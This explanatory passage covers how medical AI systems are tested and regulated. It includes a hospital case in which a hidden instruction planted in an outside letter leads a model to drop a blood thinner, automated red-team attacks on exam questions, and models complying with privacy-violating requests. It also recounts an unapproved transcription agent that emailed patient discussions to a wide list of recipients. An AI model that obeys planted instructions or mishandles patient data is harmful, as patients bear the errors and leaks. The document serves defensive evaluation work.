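In the allergy cases, the patient needs an antibiotic, and the hospital's usual choice is amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Amoxicillin is therefore wrong in the test version, where the patient is allergic to penicillin, and right in the control. A model that never listed antibiotics would pass the test version but fail the control. In the other two pairs, the correct list is the same in both versions, so the control measures how often the model makes the same mistake when nothing in the record prompts it. A doctor also checks that every planted fact could plausibly appear in a real record or, for the hidden instruction, that a real attacker could put it there.

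### Testing subgroups and changes of wording

Each of the hospital's cases contains something that could mislead the model. Other tests group ordinary cases by type of patient, or change details that should make little or no difference.

Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) audited a hip fracture model across a range of features before clinical use. According to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), they found that the model failed repeatedly under several conditions and that its sensitivity had dropped at the preset threshold. A team that checked only AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, could have missed the drop.

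With a language model, a tester can change the patient's group and leave the rest of the case the same. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that researchers tried on 16 models. In 100 questions, the models predicted a patient's healthcare costs or risk of death, and the researchers varied only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. They counted a model as equitable on a question if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, the lowest in the benchmark, and no model scored above 0.5.

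A model whose estimates change every time would fail this standard even if it treated no group worse than another, so a tester should also repeat the unchanged case to measure how much the prediction varies by itself. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the benchmark's questions and did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison. Some of the largest gaps were in fairness.

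Everyday differences in writing style can also affect a model's answers. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, collected real patient questions and had a program rewrite each one as a neutral medical description with the same clinical content. The models' lists of possible diagnoses then became shorter and more plausible, but they left out more of the likely and dangerous conditions, partly because a shorter list has room for fewer diagnoses. Still, a hospital that tested a chatbot only on tidy summaries could underestimate how many diagnoses it suggests to real patients and overestimate how often it misses a dangerous one.

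Li and colleagues also tested one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on altered exam questions. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered its accuracy by 22.2% on the MedQA licensing questions. Adding an anxious sentence or rewriting the case in the first person had smaller effects than changes to the content or format.

Some tests alter an exam question to find out whether a model can still answer it. *MedFuzz* (2024) is an early example. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of change, including adding more wrong options, burying the question in a distracting story, and inserting a physiologically impossible value. Models failed most often, 60% of the time on average, when the question was inverted, for example to ask which treatment is not suitable. A model may fail an inverted question because it handles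 "not" badly, even though it can identify the right treatment. This still matters in a hospital, where notes are full of negatives such as "no known allergies".

### Red teaming by clinicians and by programs

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail before its release. Clinicians are good at this because they know which mistakes could hurt a patient. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) grew out of a workshop where clinicians tried red teaming. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise, in which three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios about subjects ranging from drug errors to billing. The researchers tested 11 models on 690 of these, chosen at random. Some scenarios included conflicting details, missing context or a change in the patient's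 background.

Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues conclude that the worst score and the spread of scores are better guides to safety than the average. But the worst of 690 scores can depend on a single answer, which might be a rare lapse or have been graded wrongly. A tester who finds a zero should rerun that scenario and try similar ones before drawing conclusions about the model.

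Programs can try far more variations than clinicians can. In Pan and colleagues' system, a language model picks one of the six changes, reads the target's answer, and tries another change or a combination if the answer is still right, for up to five rounds. The attacks produced a wrong answer on 94% of the 100 exam questions that each model had first answered correctly. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

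These percentages come from a search for failure, so they are much higher than the rate in ordinary use. An attack that worked 43% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts on 94% of questions:

1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94

Some models may also give up a right answer simply because someone keeps questioning it. A control with five harmless changes would show how much of the 94% is due to this.

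The same study's privacy tests are easier to interpret because the first round involved no search. The researchers wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaking American or European privacy rules. The models complied with these requests 86% of the time on average, and still did so 67% of the time when the researchers added an instruction to follow the rules.

### Safety reminders and repeated runs

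Researchers led by Mount Sinai tested reminders on a much larger scale. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment, which was published in *Communications Medicine* in September. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain, on 601 cases with clinical instructions, where the models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. A short reminder encouraged the models to check or escalate any request that conflicted with safety.

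The reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. A reduction of about two-fifths is a good result for a few extra words, but the models still chose a potentially harmful action about one time in ten. The MedGuard researchers also added safety instructions, but found only limited and inconsistent improvements. The Mount Sinai reminders may have worked better because they recommended specific actions that suited the task. Telling a model to check with someone does little to help it estimate two patients' risks consistently.

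The Mount Sinai experiment produced more than 10 million outputs, but 501 of its 601 cases were variants of 50 templates. The large number of outputs makes the averages precise for these cases but does not make the cases more representative of hospital work. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not offer it as an estimate of risk in working systems.

The experiment also gives good reason to run each case more than once. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, all ten responses fell into the same category. In the rest, the category varied, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful. If a model fails on a certain record 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten independent runs still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

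The hospital runs each version of a record through the model ten times, with the settings and system prompt it plans to use with patients. The first round uses 40 pairs of records for each failure and produces 2,400 drafts in total.

### Scoring harm instead of counting mistakes

Leaving out a blood thinner is more likely to cause a stroke than misspelling a drug's name. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores the harm a model's advice could do. It has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors asked specialists, with a total of 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider. Three physicians rated each action from 1, if taking it could do severe harm, to 9, if leaving it out could do severe harm. Scores of 4 to 6 are for actions whose value is uncertain.

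The researchers compared the advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools with these lists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test, so a grader who looked only for dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

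The benchmark probably exaggerates omissions somewhat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. A physician reading the advice might also fill in such gaps.

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If each physician recognizes a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three will agree on only 51% of such errors. Requiring two of the three would catch 90%, but would also raise more false alarms. The unanimous rule suits a benchmark that compares models, but a hospital deciding whether to release a model would do better to require only two physicians to agree.

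Raters should score safety separately from correctness, because a test of correctness alone can miss a difference in safety. In *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two senior clinicians and a pharmacist judged anonymous answers that the paper's model and junior doctors gave to 30 medication cases. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in correctness, but the model's median rating for medication safety was 5 out of 5 and the doctors' was 4.

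### Errors by AI graders

Clinicians can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. Wu and colleagues checked their grader against three physicians on 1,410 labels. Its average agreement with the physicians was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians' average agreement with one another was 0.78.

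A grader can agree closely with physicians and still mismeasure harm. In *IatroBench*, two physicians applied the AI grader's scoring rules to 100 answers, and each agreed with the grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Yet the grader gave a score of zero to 86.6% of the 551 answers that a more detailed evaluation had judged to contain harmful omissions. Gringras traced the problem to the rules, which capped the omission score at 1 out of 4 for any refusal that referred the patient to usable help. The physicians followed the same rules, so their agreement could not expose the flaw. The detailed evaluation is also imperfect, because another language model carried it out and graded its own answers as well as other models'.

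AI graders can also disagree widely. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* reports a kappa of only 0.38 between two AI graders that judged which explanations of wrong exam answers were potentially dangerous. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. Gemma 3 scored social harms, such as stereotyping, at about twice the group's average, and Qwen 2.5-Coder scored factual harms at less than half the average. They used the median of the five scores so that one unusual grader couldn't decide the result. But if only two of the five detect that a vital drug is missing, the median will be a score from one of the three that missed it.

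A well-written answer can mislead a grader as well. Feier and colleagues had clinicians review 10% of their models' answers, including all the high-risk ones. Most of the corrections were in safety-critical cases such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts, where the AI grader tended to overrate sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step.

Choosing the failure in advance makes grading easier. An ordinary program, with no language model, can check whether each draft lists amoxicillin or potassium tablets, or leaves out the blood thinner. Two doctors and a pharmacist then score the harm in each draft the program flags, without knowing which version of the record it came from. They also score 300 of the other drafts, chosen at random, to look for problems nobody had listed.

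### From a release limit to a decision

The hospital sets its limit before it sees any results, because it might otherwise be tempted to accept a disappointing score. It will release the model only if, for each failure, it finds no severe errors in 300 new records. By the rule of three, the hospital could then be 95% confident that the model fails on at most 1% of such records. It counts records instead of drafts because drafts from the same record are not independent.

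The first round of 40 pairs is a cheaper search for problems that the developer can fix before the main test.

| Failure | Harmful drafts, test version | Wrong drafts, control version | Records with a harmful draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed allergy | 18 of 400 | 6 of 400 | 3 of 40 |
| False laboratory value | 92 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 17 of 40 |
| Hidden instruction | 36 of 400 | 8 of 400 | 8 of 40 |

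The model left out the blood thinner in 8 control drafts, so the hidden instruction probably accounts for about 28 of the 36 omissions. The other 8 are ordinary errors that protection against hidden text would not prevent. The false potassium value is the biggest problem. It raised the share of drafts with unnecessary potassium tablets from 1% to 23%, even though the correct result was also in the record.

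The developer uses the failures to choose specific repairs. In all three allergy records, the old note gave only the brand name of the penicillin, so they add a program that matches brand names with ingredients and checks every draft against the notes. Other new software compares laboratory values in the notes with the laboratory's own results, corrects any that differ, and deletes invisible text from letters.

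For the second round, the hospital writes 300 new pairs for each failure and varies the wording. The repaired system makes no severe error on the allergy or laboratory records. It fails on 4 of the 300 records with a planted instruction. In all 4, the instruction was visible in a letter and looked like a pharmacist's note. The true failure rate on records with a planted instruction could be as high as about 3%. About 1.5% of the control drafts are wrong, as in the first round, so the repairs have not made ordinary lists noticeably worse.

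The 1% limit applies to each failure separately, even though the three tests combined found only 4 failures in 900 records, or 0.4%. The hospital therefore releases the model only for patients whose records contain no letters from outside the hospital, and staff continue to write the other lists by hand until a new version passes.

The hospital does not assume that the pharmacist will catch the remaining errors. It could test whether pharmacists catch them by including some of the faulty drafts in a simulation. Wu and colleagues tested people and models together by asking 101 physicians to write treatment plans for the *NOHARM* cases. The physicians did better with AI assistance than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them.

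### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The developer may replace the language model, the hospital may rewrite the system prompt, or a new record system may present notes in a different order. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* points out that most safety benchmarks cover only one model and one way of using it. The hospital repeats all three tests after any such change, even those the old version passed, because fixing one failure can cause another.

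The hospital also continues to check real drafts after release. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice a language model gave in real consultations. They judged 31 to be somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 to be unsafe and inappropriate. The advice came from the system's red alerts, which flagged something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful, so the figures may not apply to its other output. A similar review of medication lists could find failures the hospital hadn't thought of, which it could then add to the next test. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Xiaoxuan Liu says health staff can use audit results to make a system safer or withdraw it completely.

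### Leaked cases and missing failures

Once test cases are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has memorized the answers. Wu and colleagues keep some of their cases private for this reason. To check that they could detect a leak, they trained one model on the public cases and included those cases in another model's prompt. Both models got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed this pattern.

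This check can detect memorized answers, but a developer can also improve a score by preparing a model for a particular kind of test. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models to resist the paper's fixed set of attacks without making the models reliable in other ways. The hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If it gives the developer the records the model failed on, it can't use them to test whether the repair works on other patients, so it writes new records for the second round.

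Testers also tend to find what they are told to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) simulated 22,500 attacks and found that the wording of the testers' instructions affected how often the attacks succeeded. A hospital could give one group of clinicians its list of failures and ask a second group, who haven't seen the list, to find anything that might hurt a patient.

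Passing a test is evidence only about the failures the test covers. The hospital's three tests check which drugs are on the list, so a draft with the right drug at ten times the right dose would pass them all. The reviewers would probably find this mistake in their random sample if it occurred in more than 1% of drafts, but probably not if it affected only one rarely used drug.

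## What regulators and hospitals require

The hospital in the last example tested its model by choice. As of December 2026, makers of medical devices in the United States and the European Union must supply evidence that their products work and are secure. But no rule in force in either place requires a device to pass a specific test for adversarial images, poisoned training data or prompt injection. General chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules.

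### US security duties for connected devices

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set duties for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that wants to sell one must give the FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security, including a way to supply patches
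- a list of the device's software components, known as a software bill of materials.

FDA guidance advises manufacturers to write a threat model and have testers try to break in. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the agency in some other way.

These duties protect against break-ins better than against adversarial attacks. Encryption would have made it much harder for Mirsky and colleagues to intercept a hospital's CT scans, but it wouldn't stop an attack that uses a patterned patch on a camera lens, because an authorized user submits the altered image by the normal route. The law doesn't mention such patches, though an FDA reviewer could ask about them.

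### A draft that names the threats

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the content of applications and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices. The draft lists data poisoning and model evasion (altering an input to get a wrong answer) among the threats to AI devices, and recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups.

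By October 2026, the FDA had still not finalized its draft guidance on AI, which will be only advisory even in its final form. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the draft drew 48 public submissions and that some commenters questioned whether it should cover all AI or only advanced types. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier priority. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

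### Software outside the device rules

Some software that influences treatment is not a device under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes a program that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the program.

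An image classifier fails the first condition. The medication-list model in the last section might meet all four, since it reads records and drafts a list for a pharmacist to check. If it does, the hospital's tests would be the only ones it had to pass. The safeguard in the fourth condition did little to help clinicians when Jabbour and colleagues gave them biased predictions with explanations.

General chatbots fall outside FDA regulation for another reason. The agency decides what to regulate based on a product's intended use, and a company that offers a chatbot for general use isn't offering it specifically for diagnosis. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's remit. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication she considered them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

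A government spokesperson told the same publication that the FDA had still not authorized any device that used generative AI. However, Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, cites UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language model (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the language model apparently doesn't make the treatment decisions.

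### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under this approach, risk depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In Innolitics's examples, advice about a cream for poison ivy is low risk, and advice about whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the chest pain advice less directive.

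The manufacturer would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten elements. Several of these elements match failures researchers have provoked on purpose.

| Element | Failures to look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Too little or too much urgency, false reassurance |
| Staying within the product's purpose | Prompt injection, emotional manipulation, refusing proper requests |
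| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Calculation | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function, accepting implausible values |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects or levels of literacy |

After these tests, the manufacturer would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the product on past patients' data, or in a clinic with its output hidden from staff. Riskier products might need a prospective study. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency may sometimes want to evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team, which would help expose automation bias.

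None of this is binding, since the FDA presents the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which notes that the agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA hasn't explained how manufacturers should derive their pass marks. Resisting 90% of prompt injections might be acceptable for a product that suggests skin creams, but probably not for one that adjusts insulin.

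### What the EU will require from 2028

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples.

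Article 9 requires developers to test a system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 14 requires them to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

The Act does not say which attacks to try or how many a system must withstand, and these choices could greatly change the test results. When Ma and colleagues attacked a skin model, PGD did far more damage than FGSM under the same limit on the perturbation. A manufacturer that tried only the weaker attack would report a much better result. Technical standards could settle such details, but they were not ready when the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

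The EU AI Act applies in addition to the EU's existing rules for medical devices. An AI device counts as high-risk if those rules require an outside organization, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI devices. Industry associations wanted a single set of rules, and the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter direct requirements. The final agreement kept both sets of rules but lets the European Commission limit requirements in the Act that the device rules already cover.

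Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026. They moved the Act's start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a separate date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The requirements could still change, because the Commission has proposed regulating medical devices mainly under the device rules, with the Act applying only to a limited extent.

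Until then, manufacturers only have to follow the device rules. These require a clinical evaluation, risk management and protection against unauthorized access, but don't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British regulators are also still working on a framework for generative AI.

### A retinal classifier and a chatbot under the same laws

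The FDA has a specific regulation for software that, like LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The company selling the software must supply clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also test whether users can operate the program properly. The camera requirement is a compulsory targeted test, since a change of camera is a known cause of failure. But the company doesn't have to test the program against PGD attacks or an adversarial patch on the lens.

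If a company offers a general chatbot and doesn't market it for any medical purpose, no US device rule requires the company to supply evidence about the chatbot's medical answers. Since August 2025, separate rules in the EU's AI Act have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to such things as public health or safety. A developer could do this without checking whether its chatbot underestimates severe asthma, as ChatGPT Health did in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

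| Evidence | Classifier, US | Classifier, EU | Chatbot, US | Chatbot, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not required | Not required |
| Results for subgroups | Advised | Compulsory from August 2028, where appropriate | Not required | Not required |
| Protection against break-ins | Compulsory | Compulsory | No device rule | Compulsory for the most capable models |
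| Resistance to poisoning and altered inputs | Advised in a draft | Measures compulsory from August 2028, where appropriate | Not required | Adversarial testing for large-scale risks only |

The chatbot probably receives a much wider range of medical questions than the classifier does, but its developer has to supply far less medical evidence. If the developer began to promote the chatbot for diagnosing patients, the device rules could apply. Covington complains that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle when those rules apply.

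### Checks before and after a hospital buys a model

Hospitals fill some of these gaps themselves. Owens told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres closely examine AI tools for safety and effectiveness. She thought vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but said that in her experience they did not always.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, published in October 2026, includes a checklist that divides the vetting of language models among three groups. Before a model goes into use, the developer documents where its training data came from and how anyone has modified it. The hospital's IT security staff verify these records and test the model for backdoors. A clinical committee decides what the model may do, then tests it with unsafe requests and realistic cases that take several steps to solve. If a model fails a late check after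 passing the earlier ones, the hospital should investigate instead of just rejecting it, because the failure could be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

Once the model is in use, the hospital limits what the model can access, keeps logs and repeats adversarial tests as new methods appear. For example, a discharge assistant could draft changes to a patient's medication, but a clinician would have to approve them. The article also advises keeping passwords and patient data out of the system prompt. In one experiment it cites, an attack over several turns of conversation raised the rate at which ten models leaked their prompts from 17.7% to 86.2%.

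The paper presents this as a conceptual framework that still needs validation in real hospitals, and parts of it may be hard to carry out. It predicts that tests of clinical reasoning will expose a poisoned model more readily than exam questions do. But either kind of test can reveal a planted falsehood only if it covers the poisoned subject. Testing for backdoors also requires specialists, whom a small hospital may not have.

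US hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties don't cover software that isn't a device. Reporting also depends on someone connecting the harm to the model, which is unlikely if a doctor accepted its wrong advice.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

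### AI agents that nobody approved

A hospital can't review a tool it doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The figure doesn't show how many tools lacked approval or how dangerous they were, and Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security. The survey also found that 28% of organizations already had agents in regular use and another 44% were testing them.

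An unapproved agent can cause harm without an attacker. In 2024, an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An agent with access to health records could do more damage, particularly if someone took control of it through prompt injection.

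An agent may misuse access it legitimately has, so passwords alone don't solve this. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends giving an agent permission for one task and a limited time. An agent that summarizes a record could then read that record for a few minutes but couldn't change a prescription. This limits the damage even when a prompt injection succeeds.

### Whether stricter evidence is worth the delay

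Companies warn that more demanding rules could keep useful products from patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk on two scales but argues that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay access and discourage investment. In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe complained of duplicated requirements and asked for a start date of August 2029, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

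The complaint about duplication is fair for paperwork such as risk management files, which both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules require. It is weaker for adversarial examples and data poisoning, which only the AI Act names. Cost is a better argument against prospective studies, which take months and need patients, than against gradient attacks, which a manufacturer can run on its own classifier with stored images. Fixing the weaknesses an attack reveals may be much more expensive than running it.

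Safety researchers worry that current evidence depends too much on average performance, and the FDA shares part of this concern. Medical Device Network reports that many AI devices on the US market were evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that the agency has acknowledged such tests aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in a clinic where conditions change. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* also argues that standard benchmarks often miss sophisticated attacks.

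The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose income comes from device applications, strongly favours this. It argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and test only one version of a product, while monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. Lenz writes that the agency has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

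Monitoring is well suited to dataset shift, which develops after sale, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose a product gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and produces 20,000 answers a month, of which clinicians review 300 at random. They would see a dangerous answer about once every 33 months, and by then about 67 patients would have received one. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but a targeted test could find it before the first sale if the manufacturer thought to look for it.
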